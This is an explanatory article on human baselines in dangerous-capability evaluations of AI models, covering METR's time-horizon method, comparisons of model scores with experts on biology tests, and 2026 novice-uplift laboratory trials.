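# Are human baselines necessary to interpret dangerous-capability evaluation results?

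## What a human baseline is and why evaluators disagree about it

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as carry out a cyberattack or help someone make a biological weapon. AI companies run these tests before they release a model. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and independent groups such as METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) run them too. The results inform decisions about safeguards, because several leading developers have published safety policies with capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which a developer or government requires stronger safeguards.

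A human baseline is the measured performance (time, score or success rate) of a described group of people on the same tasks given to a model. It can help evaluators decide which side of a threshold the model falls on. A specialist's guess at how people would do is an expert estimate rather than a baseline. A claim that a model beats "humans" is hard to interpret without a description of the group.

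Evaluators want a baseline because the meaning of a model's score depends on what it is compared with. Suppose a model gets 60% on a test that requires it to find the fault in failed laboratory procedures. If working virologists with a search engine get 35%, the model is better at this task than they are. If they get 95%, the model misses many faults that they would catch. If second-year biology students with the same search engine also get 60%, the model may add little to what an amateur can already find, whatever the virologists score. Random guessing is another point of comparison, and it would average 20% if every question offered five answers.

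Even a good comparison on a troubleshooting test doesn't establish a risk of harm, since amateurs may fail at a different step. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends reading a safety evaluation like any other experiment, by asking what the experimenters measured and which claims the measurement supports. At talks with AI companies that UK AISI has written up, attendees noted that some evaluations, such as scores on public benchmarks, do not measure risk. They left open whether evaluators should work from a theory of how the measured ability would lead to harm.

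### Three jobs for a human comparison

"Compare the model with people" can mean three different things.

Evaluators can time people to measure how difficult tasks are, without having to judge whether a model does better or worse than those people. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) say in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that the real-world meaning of benchmark scores is unclear, and propose describing tasks by how long they take skilled people. METR keeps a running record of such measurements in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It first estimates how long an expert needs for each task, then fits a curve to each model's results.

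Evaluators can also put the model's score beside the score of a named group. OpenAI's o1-preview, a model from September 2024, scored 81% on ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice test of spotting errors in biology protocols, and 36% on BioLP-bench, a test of much the same skill. That looks like a collapse. But human experts scored about 79% on ProtocolQA and an estimated 38% on BioLP-bench, so the model was roughly level with them both times and the second test is probably just harder. (The experts were not the same kind of people, though. The author of BioLP-bench, short of money, used graduate students, while the makers of ProtocolQA used PhD-level scientists.)

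The remaining purpose of a human baseline is to show what people can do without AI. In an uplift study, a control group works without the model and the evaluators measure how much better others do with it. OpenAI figures from August and September 2024 suggest how far this uplift can diverge from a model's own score. On long questions about biological threats, novices scored 20–30% with the internet and 50–70% with help from GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, while GPT-4o alone scored around zero. OpenAI may have changed the questions or the marking between the two publications, so the gap is suggestive at most. In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) regard misuse tests as essentially tests of a person and an AI working together, and think that testing the AI alone would greatly underestimate the risks.

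Evaluators who don't measure human performance can use other points of reference. They can run an absolute test, which checks only whether the model achieved a defined harmful or precursor result, such as breaking into a practice network. They can ask specialists to judge which scores or answers would be alarming. Or they can compare the model with other models, often its predecessors.

### The quarrel over o1-preview

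Under OpenAI's 2024 policy, a model was "medium" risk if it helped existing experts create a known chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat, and "high" risk if it enabled anyone with basic training, such as an introductory biology course, to create one. OpenAI had committed not to deploy a high-risk model until safeguards brought the risk down. It rated o1-preview medium, reasoning that creating such a threat takes hands-on laboratory skills that the model could not replace. OpenAI was still developing a practical test of this with Los Alamos National Laboratory, so it relied on three written tests.

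Luca Righetti, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued that a written test can rule out that a model could help novices if the test is clearly easier than coaching a novice through the work and the model clearly fails it. He looked for clear failures and mostly did not find them.

| Test | o1-preview | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA (errors in protocols) | 81% | about 79%, with internet search |
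| Gryphon tacit-knowledge test (unwritten laboratory know-how) | 69% | no published score |
| Cloning Scenarios (planning how to join pieces of DNA) | 39% | 60%, with specialist software |

OpenAI reported the ProtocolQA result without the experts' score, which the test's makers had already published. On the Gryphon test, outsiders could not interpret the score of 69%. Righetti noted that hard multiple-choice tests often contain disputed questions. In GPQA, a well-known test of graduate-level science, only 74% of questions have uncontroversially correct answers, so 69% on the Gryphon test might already be as high as an expert can score. Experts clearly outscored o1-preview on Cloning Scenarios, but they had DNA software that the model lacked, and the test was designed to measure whether models can assist professional biologists, without considering bioterrorism.

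Righetti concluded only that nobody could tell from these tests whether o1-preview met OpenAI's definition of high risk, and that perhaps OpenAI could not either. That seems right. A near-expert score on a written test removes one argument for safety, but it doesn't show that a novice with the model could do the work. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined transcripts from a 2025 laboratory study and found that the models had frequently given novices incorrect advice, although accuracy had risen by 2026.

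In 2025 a critic who followed the companies' safety claims complained more broadly that companies publish strong results without explaining why those results indicate safety. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices make known biological threats, and reported four biology tests of o3, its new model that spring. o3 scored close to the maximum on one test and matched or clearly beat the experts on the others. OpenAI did not explain how it concluded from these results that o3 was still below the threshold for meaningfully helping novices. So even with a human baseline, a reader may be unable to interpret the results if the developer never says what passing it implies.

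Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro had the opposite gap. It compared the model's scores on six chemistry and biology tests with those of other Gemini models, which showed improvement but not how the model compared with experts. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) added the expert scores in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The comparison on the virology test is less reliable, as Reed and colleagues acknowledge, because the experts had to pick out every correct answer while Gemini had to pick only one. This difference matters a good deal, since o3 scored 59% on the same test in the easier format and 44% in the harder one.

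Reed and colleagues also examined OpenAI's report on o3 and Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4. They found no concrete statement in any of the three reports of which results would have overturned the developer's conclusion. Their sample is small and comes from a few months of 2025, but *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) says it is still frequently unclear how evaluators carried out their assessments.

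### What makes a baseline sound

In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) call human baselines "vital" for interpreting evaluations, but they think researchers collect and document them too loosely to support common claims of "super-human" performance. They built a checklist from the literature on measurement and on AI evaluation and used it to review 115 baselines. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), including Wei, list the main pitfalls from that review: small samples, samples of whoever was easy to recruit, different test items for people and models, and no statement of uncertainty.

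*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) draws on the review to propose a standard for how developers should report chemical and biological tests. Under STREAM, a developer that uses a human baseline must state how many people took part, their qualifications and scores, and how much time and what resources they had. For full credit, it must also state how it recruited and motivated them, how uncertain the scores are, and where the human test differed from the model's.

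Who should be in the baseline group depends on the question. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. That sample suits a question about general ability, but not a threshold about whether a model can stand in for a virologist. Who counts as an expert also depends on the topic. In a made-up report that McCaslin and colleagues wrote to illustrate the standard, microbiologists average 71.2% on questions about modifying pathogens and 58.3% on questions about delivering them.

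A small sample makes a baseline imprecise. In the same example, the 15 experts average 62%, with a 95% confidence interval from 51.7% to 72.3%. Models scoring 60% and 70% both fall inside that interval, so the baseline cannot show whether either differs from the average expert. The interval's width shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of people, so halving it would take about four times as many experts, or 60. At the example's pay of $200 an hour for up to eight hours, basic wages for this one test would rise from as much as $24,000 to as much as $96,000.

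Time, pay and tools affect whether people show what they can do. A hurried or bored expert scores low, and a baseline that is too low makes the model look more dangerous than it is. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* reports that METR plays down its own figures on how reliably people finish long tasks because the participants had poor incentives to complete them. Unequal tools can instead make the model look less dangerous than it is, as the DNA software in Cloning Scenarios may have done. The obvious remedy, which *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* also recommends, is to give people and models the same instructions, answer format and tools. A test built for models may still need a new interface before people can use it properly, and McCaslin and colleagues want developers to disclose such changes.

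STREAM lets developers omit a human baseline if they explain why and supply another reference point. McCaslin and colleagues expect most valid reasons to be of two kinds. Measuring people may be infeasible because of cost, law or danger (researchers cannot ask volunteers to synthesise a prohibited substance, for example), or uninformative because people find the tasks trivial or weaker models already score far above experts. For a model behind the frontier, the reference point can be a stronger model's score; otherwise, a panel of specialists can agree on which scores would worry them. McCaslin and colleagues are wary of routinely comparing models with each other, since each release can look only a little stronger than the last while the absolute level becomes alarming. The standard covers only reporting, so a developer could satisfy it by honestly describing a weak baseline.

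### Stated arguments and silent practice

Wei et al. take the strongest position in favour of human baselines. McCaslin et al. and Reed et al. come close, treating expert performance as usually the best reference point for chemical and biological tests. Reed et al. add that a score below expert level can serve as a natural threshold for ruling out risk. Romero et al. also want a human reference but object to the phrase "human-level" because its meaning shifts with the test and the sample. They would rate tasks on a logarithmic scale by the share of the world's population that could do them. If each level stood for a tenfold drop in that share, a task that one person in a hundred can do would be at level 2.

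Few authors argue outright that human baselines are unnecessary, and the arguments that come closest are narrower than they look. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) says that evaluators who test whether a model could cause harm on its own "are not comparing against a human baseline" and must find something close to the true limit of its abilities. The remark is about elicitation, the work of getting a model to show all it can do. The "baseline" there seems to be what human attackers could get out of the model, which doesn't limit what the model could do when acting for itself. This is a good reason to elicit the model's abilities more thoroughly, but it leaves open how to interpret the resulting score.

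Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, compare giving a model an IQ or personality test to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm, which may produce a reading even though the robot has no pulse. Test designers calibrate these tests on people, and the link between answers and trait may not hold for a machine. They criticize claims about intelligence and personality, but accept that comparing scores can be informative. The same worry applies when evaluators infer broader competence from a dangerous-capability score. A person who scores 80% on a virology test probably has a good deal of other laboratory competence, but a model with the same score may not. Kulveit and colleagues object to contests between a lone model and a lone human, and propose including more people in evaluations.

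It is much more common for evaluators to omit a human baseline, which implies that baselines are unnecessary, a position nobody has defended. Google DeepMind, for example, compared Gemini only with other Gemini models. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed papers on AI benchmarks of all kinds and found that 146 presented a human baseline and 305 did not. Cost, haste or legal trouble could explain many of those omissions, so they are poor evidence of what the researchers believe about baselines.

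## Timing experts to measure how hard a task is

METR does measure people. It gives each model a time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert time, at which METR expects the model to succeed at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours. The model usually finishes these tasks several times faster than the expert.

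### From timed attempts to a horizon

The method starts with a set of tasks. Kwa and colleagues used 170, all scored automatically and mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest take a few seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. Converting data from one format to another takes about an hour, and speeding up a program that simulates financial trades takes eight hours.

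METR then timed skilled professionals, who had about five years' experience on average, on most of the tasks. They generally had the same instructions and tools as the models, and METR asked them to work as fast as they could. The 2025 paper draws on more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. Kwa and colleagues had no human times for 21 tasks, so they used researchers' estimates.

METR combines the completion times for each task into one number by taking the geometric mean of the successful attempts. Two runs of 30 and 120 minutes give 60 minutes, where an ordinary average would give 75, so one slow person has less influence. The exceptions are seven research-engineering tasks, which METR rates at eight hours each. To pass one of these, a model must match the average score that people reached in about that time.

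Next the model attempts each task several times (about eight in the 2025 paper, six now). METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Fitting the curve means finding the h and b that best match the model's passes and failures. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and the probability of success is 50%.

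If a model has h = 240 minutes and b = 0.6, a one-hour task is two doublings shorter than its horizon, so its chance of success is 1/(1 + exp(−1.2)), or about 77%. A 16-hour task is two doublings longer, and the chance is about 23%. Setting P to 0.8 and solving for t gives an 80% horizon of roughly 48 minutes, about 2.3 doublings shorter than h. That is a fifth of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found a similar ratio in real models, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

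The curve doesn't show how much a model's success varies among tasks of similar length. According to METR, GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at around a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest. So a model may be quite reliable at a particular harmful task that is longer than its horizon.

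The 80% figure needs more caution than the 50% figure because both come from the same h and b. METR (2026) acknowledges that if a model improves on tasks far beyond its horizon, the fitted curve flattens and the model's 80% horizon can fall. Moss (2026) argues in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that the published 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude.

Finally, METR plots each model's horizon against its release date. In the 2025 paper, horizons rose from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3. The best models' horizon doubled about every seven months (207 days).

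### What timing errors do to the result

If every human time is twice what it should be, every horizon also comes out twice as long as it should be, because the formula depends only on the ratio of h to t. The doubling time doesn't change. Even a tenfold error amounts to only 3.3 doublings, which at seven months each moves the date when models reach a given horizon by nearly two years. A forecaster might tolerate that error, but it is too large for someone deciding whether today's model can do a day of skilled hacking.

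An error that grows with task length changes the measured doubling time. If the best recorded horizon rises from one hour to 16 hours in 16 months, it doubles four times, or once every four months. But if the one-hour times are right and the 16-hour tasks would really take a good expert only eight hours, the horizon doubles only three times, or once every 5.3 months.

Using expert estimates instead of measured times can distort the trend in time horizons as well as their level. Kwa and colleagues may have run into this when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real software repositories. Its task times are estimates of how long an engineer familiar with the code would need. The doubling time was about 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for 2024 models. They suspect that the estimates were too low, particularly for the easier tasks, which would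 make early horizons too short and growth too steep.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis allowing for uncertainty in the human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people shifted the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Taking failed human attempts into account raised horizons by 28–47%. People who failed would presumably have needed longer to finish, so averaging only the successful attempts underestimates how long a task takes. This matters because only 286 of the 558 attempts on the longer task sets in the 2025 data succeeded.

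ErnestScribbler could not test one bias that might change the doubling time. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, the recorded times for those tasks are too short compared with the rest, and horizons have been growing faster than the chart shows. The 10% figure is reassuring only about errors that an outsider can simulate from METR's data, which do not include this one.

The choice of tasks has made more difference than any of these corrections. In January 2026 METR released a revised suite of 228 tasks, and its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

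Even if experts were timed perfectly, the tasks that take them longer might not be harder for a model. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) used the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks to estimate each task's difficulty for AI, letting the data determine how difficulty rises with human time. METR's formula assumes that difficulty rises in a straight line when human time is plotted on a logarithmic scale. Nguyen and Fithian found that this is close to correct, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where difficulty hardly changes.

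A model that moves from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon has therefore improved much less than one that moves from 30 minutes to five hours, although both horizons grew tenfold. The correction mostly affects models of the GPT-4 era. For the strongest models, the old and new curves nearly coincide, and Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend. But they warn that nobody knows whether the line stays straight beyond about 30 hours, the length of the longest current tasks.

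### Estimates in place of measurements

Those longer tasks are the ones that now matter, but people have attempted few of them. By Nguyen and Fithian's count, 29% of the human times in METR's January 2026 suite are expert estimates, including the times for 26 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

| Task suite | Tasks of 8 hours or more | Human times for those tasks | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
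| METR software tasks, March 2025 | 14 | 6 measured | 5.4 months (since 2023) |
| METR software tasks, January 2026 | 31 | 5 measured | 4.3 months (since 2023) |
| UK AISI cyber tasks, February 2026 | 6 | a few timed attempts | 4.7 months (since late 2024) |

An obvious reason is the amount of expert time required. Nguyen and Fithian put the typical number of human attempts at about four per task. Four attempts at a 40-hour task take 160 hours of skilled work even if everyone succeeds. Twenty such tasks would take 3,200 hours, more than all the human attempts in the 2025 paper combined.

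METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, didn't take the 12 hours literally, partly because there are few long tasks and their completion times are more often guessed than those of shorter tasks.

She also blamed saturation, which occurs when models pass nearly every task in a test, so the test no longer distinguishes between them. When so few failures remain, small decisions in the analysis have large effects. METR (2026) reported that one correction to the curve-fitting cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed older models' horizons less. By May 2026, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

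UK AISI met the same limit in cybersecurity. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute timed experts on over a third of the tasks in its suite and used expert estimates for the rest. The tasks ask a model to find and exploit weaknesses in self-contained systems. The institute mainly reports 80% horizons, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 16 minutes. In November 2025 it estimated that horizons were doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months, and leaving out any single model kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

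Then Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded both trends. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them. Both models had a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes) per task. UK AISI keeps this limit to compare models over time, and says that results under it understate what the models can do. Without the limit, success rates are so high that the institute cannot calculate a horizon.

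UK AISI still considers human baselines worth having because they are "a more objective measure of task difficulty than alternative metrics". That is fair for the tasks it timed, but for the others it relies on experts' guesses, which it admits could be too high or too low. Better timing also would not fix saturation, since a model that passes every task has no measurable time horizon.

METR responded by adding longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the new results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), citing the news site The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months.

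The update has an appendix on difficulty estimation and baselining. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the added tasks as ones "estimated to take humans far longer" than those in the original suite. The working-week figure therefore probably depends heavily on expert estimates, which makes it a less reliable human comparison than the two-hour horizons of 2025. Extrapolating from it is even riskier. Moss fitted four plausible trends to METR's earlier data, and they matched the past equally well but gave very different forecasts.

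### Objections to the method

Some critics doubt that METR timed the right people. Its contractors were slow because they didn't know the projects they were working on. When Kwa and colleagues tried the method on real changes to METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained it. The models' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times, but lower than the maintainers' times would predict. METR accepts that its times are probably too long for an experienced insider, and recommends reading a two-hour horizon as two hours of work by a new hire or freelancer. These are reasonable people to time for some dangerous tasks, since someone breaking into an unfamiliar network also starts without context.

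*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues for comparing models' success rates with those of METR's participants, even though the participants' weak incentives are hard to excuse. People also fail more often as tasks get longer, so a fixed 50% or 80% target may be higher than people's success rate on long tasks.

This comparison magnifies any fault in the baseline. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* gives one result in its title, but Claude Opus 4.5's horizon on this measure falls to 35.9 minutes if well-paid people would do about twice as well on METR's longest tasks. The same assumption moves the forecast date for human-level performance much less, from early to late 2026. METR's fixed targets avoid the problem because they use only the times of people who succeeded, not how many succeeded.

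Human time is also an imperfect predictor of difficulty for AI, since tasks that take people equally long can differ widely in difficulty for models. Kwa and colleagues reply that a batch of unusually easy tasks raises every model's horizon together, so the trend is more trustworthy than any one model's figure. That argument works within METR's suite, where Nguyen and Fithian agree that human time is a strong predictor overall, but it doesn't necessarily apply to other work. Nguyen and Fithian cite a METR study of video-understanding tasks and a study of labour-market tasks by other researchers, both of which found that human time predicted AI success poorly. An evaluator who wanted a time horizon for biological weapons work would first have to show that human time predicts AI success on those tasks.

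*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (Lewis, 2026) objects to every existing measure of AI capability because none has units of equal size, as the Celsius scale does. The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes is a good example. The objection counts against claims such as "progress is exponential", but it matters less when an evaluator only wants to know whether a model can now do a certain kind of task.

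The most damaging evidence comes from data OpenAI published in November 2026 on how well its models handle tasks inside the company. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares these data with METR-style horizons derived from the models' scores on an index of many benchmarks. At 80% success, the METR-style estimates were 33 times longer than the horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks. At that ratio, a benchmark horizon of eight hours corresponds to about 15 minutes of real work. Some of the gap may come from converting index scores into horizons, since METR did not measure these horizons itself.

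METR has long said that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on "messier" tasks, such as those with less clear feedback, but improved at a similar rate on them. If that still held, the gap between benchmark tasks and real work would act like a constant timing error, and a 33-fold gap would mean a delay of about five doublings, or 18 months at the November pace. But Naam reports that the gap is widening, and that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the METR trend would predict. If so, the benchmark doubling time is wrong for real work too. Four months of data from one company can't settle this, but they are a good reason not to treat a benchmark horizon as a forecast of what a model could do in a long, untidy operation.

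### Inferring human times from model results

Because timing people is expensive, evaluators might instead estimate human times from models' results. *BRIDGE* (2026) criticizes METR's approach for requiring a dedicated human study for each benchmark. It estimates each task's difficulty from which models pass and fail it, then converts difficulty into human time. Once they have this conversion, evaluators can predict human times for a new benchmark without recruiting anyone.

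This reduces the need for people but doesn't remove it, because the conversion has to be calibrated with human times. Its accuracy also depends on how closely a task's difficulty for AI tracks the time a person needs. Nguyen and Fithian estimate that between 2 and 30 minutes, tasks of very different human length are about equally difficult for AI, so a model's results in that range provide little information about how long a person would need. Beyond 30 hours, there is hardly any data to calibrate against. If every model passes a task, or none does, the results give only a limit on its difficulty.

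An evaluator who only wants to know how fast models are improving may not need the conversion to human time. Nguyen and Fithian also calculated an ability score for each model that isn't expressed in human time. After rescaling, these scores followed METR's chart almost exactly (R² = 0.996). Their statistical model used human times to help estimate difficulty, so the trend still depends partly on human data. Another measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines many benchmarks into one score without tying it to human time, but the score is harder to interpret. Evaluators do need human times to say that a model's horizon is 12 hours, and for tasks of that length those times are mostly estimates.

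## Comparing AI with experts, and people with and without AI

Time horizons suit dangers in which a model does the work itself. In biology, the usual fear is that a model will coach a person. Evaluators can compare the model's score with experts' scores, or run an uplift study that compares people using the model with a control group working without it. A model that outscores virologists has not been shown to help an amateur do a virologist's work.

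### Scores beside experts' scores

UK AISI tests models on two private question sets, one in chemistry and one in biology. Each has more than 280 open-ended questions about experiment design, laboratory technique and general knowledge. Experts averaged 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology. Models first outscored the biology experts in early 2024. By 2025, according to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best models scored up to 60% higher than those experts, which works out to a score of about 61%. Models have also outscored the chemistry experts, but by a smaller margin.

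The experts held PhDs or had what UK AISI counted as equivalent experience, such as four years in biosecurity policy. Policy specialists may know less about laboratory technique than working biologists, so the experts' 38% could understate what a working biologist would score. UK AISI also warns in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that a model needs far more than knowledge to match the laboratory support a PhD researcher gives.

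The Virology Capabilities Test comes closer to that kind of support because it tests troubleshooting in practical work. Experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except AI and colleagues. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that they averaged 22%. OpenAI's o3 scored 44% in 2025 and beat 94% of the virologists, even on questions from their own specialities. The leading models also match or exceed experts on *ABC-Bench* (2026), which uses multi-step tasks that need both biology and software skills instead of questions.

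A company can use experts' test scores as a warning level, arguing that a model scoring below them gives worse advice than a real expert and so needs lighter safeguards. In a post on lessons from a laboratory trial, METR (2026) says that companies relied on this argument until recently, but that it no longer works because models now outscore experts on most of these tests.

An expert score also stops being informative once models exceed it. If the warning level is 22%, models that score 44% and 80% both lead to the same conclusion, that someone should run a harder test.

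### Which expert?

"Better than experts" can mean better than the best expert, the median expert or the average of a pooled group. The difference matters when interpreting *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which tested how well models plan experiments in AI research, another ability that developers' safety policies track. A model or human expert proposes each experiment and a fixed coding agent runs it, for up to 40 hours of computing on one chip in total. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts for eight tasks, at least two per task, and used the best human attempt on each task as the baseline.

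Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as this baseline (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it typically needed less than half the computing time to reach the same result. Its final results were only 14% better, so the size of its advantage also depends on the measure.

The best attempt is a demanding standard because the baseline combines the winners of eight separate contests. Suppose three experts need 15, 30 and 60 hours to reach some score and a model needs 20. The model is slower than the best expert, 1.5 times as fast as the median expert and 1.75 times as fast as the pooled average of 35 hours. It would stay below a warning level set at "expert performance" only if it were compared with the best expert.

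A best-of-group baseline also tends to rise as evaluators recruit more people, while a median doesn't. The TasteVal baseline used only about three experts per task, so it is probably well below the best the profession could do.

Setting a warning threshold at the level of the median experts rather than the best can change when models cross it. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. If the best experts are twice as efficient as the median ones, models would have crossed the median threshold about three months before the higher one. GPT-6 Astra may still be below the higher threshold. It was 1.6 times as efficient as the best experts, but the interval runs from 0.77 to 3.02.

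*ABC-Bench* avoids the choice by reporting a model's average score as a percentile among the experts. The percentile is more informative, but it needs a decent number of experts, because in a group of twelve each one accounts for about eight percentile points.

### The case for a control group

Comparing a model with experts, however well chosen, doesn't show whether a person could use what the model knows. In 2024 Righetti, the critic of OpenAI's o1-preview tests, complained that whenever models pass a biology test, companies write a slightly harder one. He feared that models would pass every available test while decision-makers still thought the evidence too weak to justify costly safeguards.

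His remedy was to start from a test that would convince almost everybody and work backwards. Researchers would ask non-experts to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish, giving half an AI mentor and the other half only the internet. Each participant would get $50,000, three months, a basic laboratory and a large reward for success. An expert could supervise for safety, and a trusted team could take over the most sensitive steps.

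The control group matters because the success rate with AI doesn't by itself show how much the AI helped. If 40% succeed with the model and 5% without it, the model is a serious problem. If 40% succeed in both groups, the biological risk is alarming, but the AI made no difference, so restricting it would not reduce the danger much. Righetti left open how much success should count as frightening, and whether 5% would be enough.

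OpenAI had already run a smaller, written version. In *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), it gave half of 50 biology experts and half of 50 students access to GPT-4, and the rest only the internet. GPT-4 raised accuracy on a ten-point scale by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students. Neither gain was statistically significant, and the study was too small to detect anything but very large effects. OpenAI treated a score of 8 out of 10 as a mark of increased concern, but said it did not know what size of effect would be meaningful.

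### The trials of 2026

Righetti later joined METR and was a senior author of *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), the closest study so far to the trial he had proposed. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either AI and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76). Everyone received four hours of training in using AI. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt, without human guidance, five tasks that model the work of producing a virus. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the usual safety filters. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

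The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group managed it, and five in the control group.

The other results slightly favor AI. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. The largest difference was on the easiest core task, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it (P = 0.059). The AI group also had higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues then pooled all five tasks in one statistical model, which estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate deserves less weight because they chose the model after seeing how few successes the planned analysis had to work with.

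Zhang and colleagues studied 57 novices on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. The 47 who could program were randomly assigned to work with or without AI, usually for a single task. The other ten, who had no science background, were not randomised and alternated between the two conditions.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) repeats the claim that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. It compares the odds of being right, meaning the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Accuracy rose from about 5% to 17%, a little more than threefold.

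UK AISI found a similar result for planning. It asked people without a scientific background to write a laboratory protocol, and those with AI were considerably more likely to write a feasible one.

| Study | Task | Internet only | With AI | Effect (confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Complete three core laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | risk ratio 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
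| Zhang and colleagues | Answer or solve computer-based tasks | about 5% | about 17% | odds ratio 4.16 (2.63–6.87) |
| UK AISI | Write a feasible protocol | not given | not given | odds ratio 4.7 (2.8–7.9) |

### Did beating experts predict uplift?

The models' high scores on biology tests did not carry over to the laboratory, although forecasters had expected them to. Hong and colleagues chose the models for those scores, including o3, which had outscored 94% of virologists. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Hong and colleagues report a forecast that 12% of participants would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it.

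The prediction was more accurate on computer-based tests, but still unreliable. Novices with AI scored 28% on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with 5% for novices without it and 22% for experts. On a molecular biology test, however, novices with AI scored only 25%, below the experts' 33%, even though AI alone scored 49%.

AI gave no advantage on one long virology task, where participants scored 58% without it and 53% with it. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because they gave every participant the key research paper. If so, part of the uplift elsewhere came from AI helping people find the right information, and giving the control group a good reading list would have reduced it.

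Hong and colleagues suggest that novices could not recognise bad answers or did not know what to ask next. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The novices seem to have lacked hands-on skill, which a chatbot cannot supply.

The reanalysis by Rodriguez and colleagues complicates this explanation. They looked at one task in which participants had to choose the right materials, which takes no manual skill, before doing the practical work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly, and 12 of them (21%) went on to succeed. But many of the 56 had requested both right and wrong materials. Laboratory notebooks showed that only 29 ended up using a combination and method that could have worked, and the success rate among those 29 was 41%.

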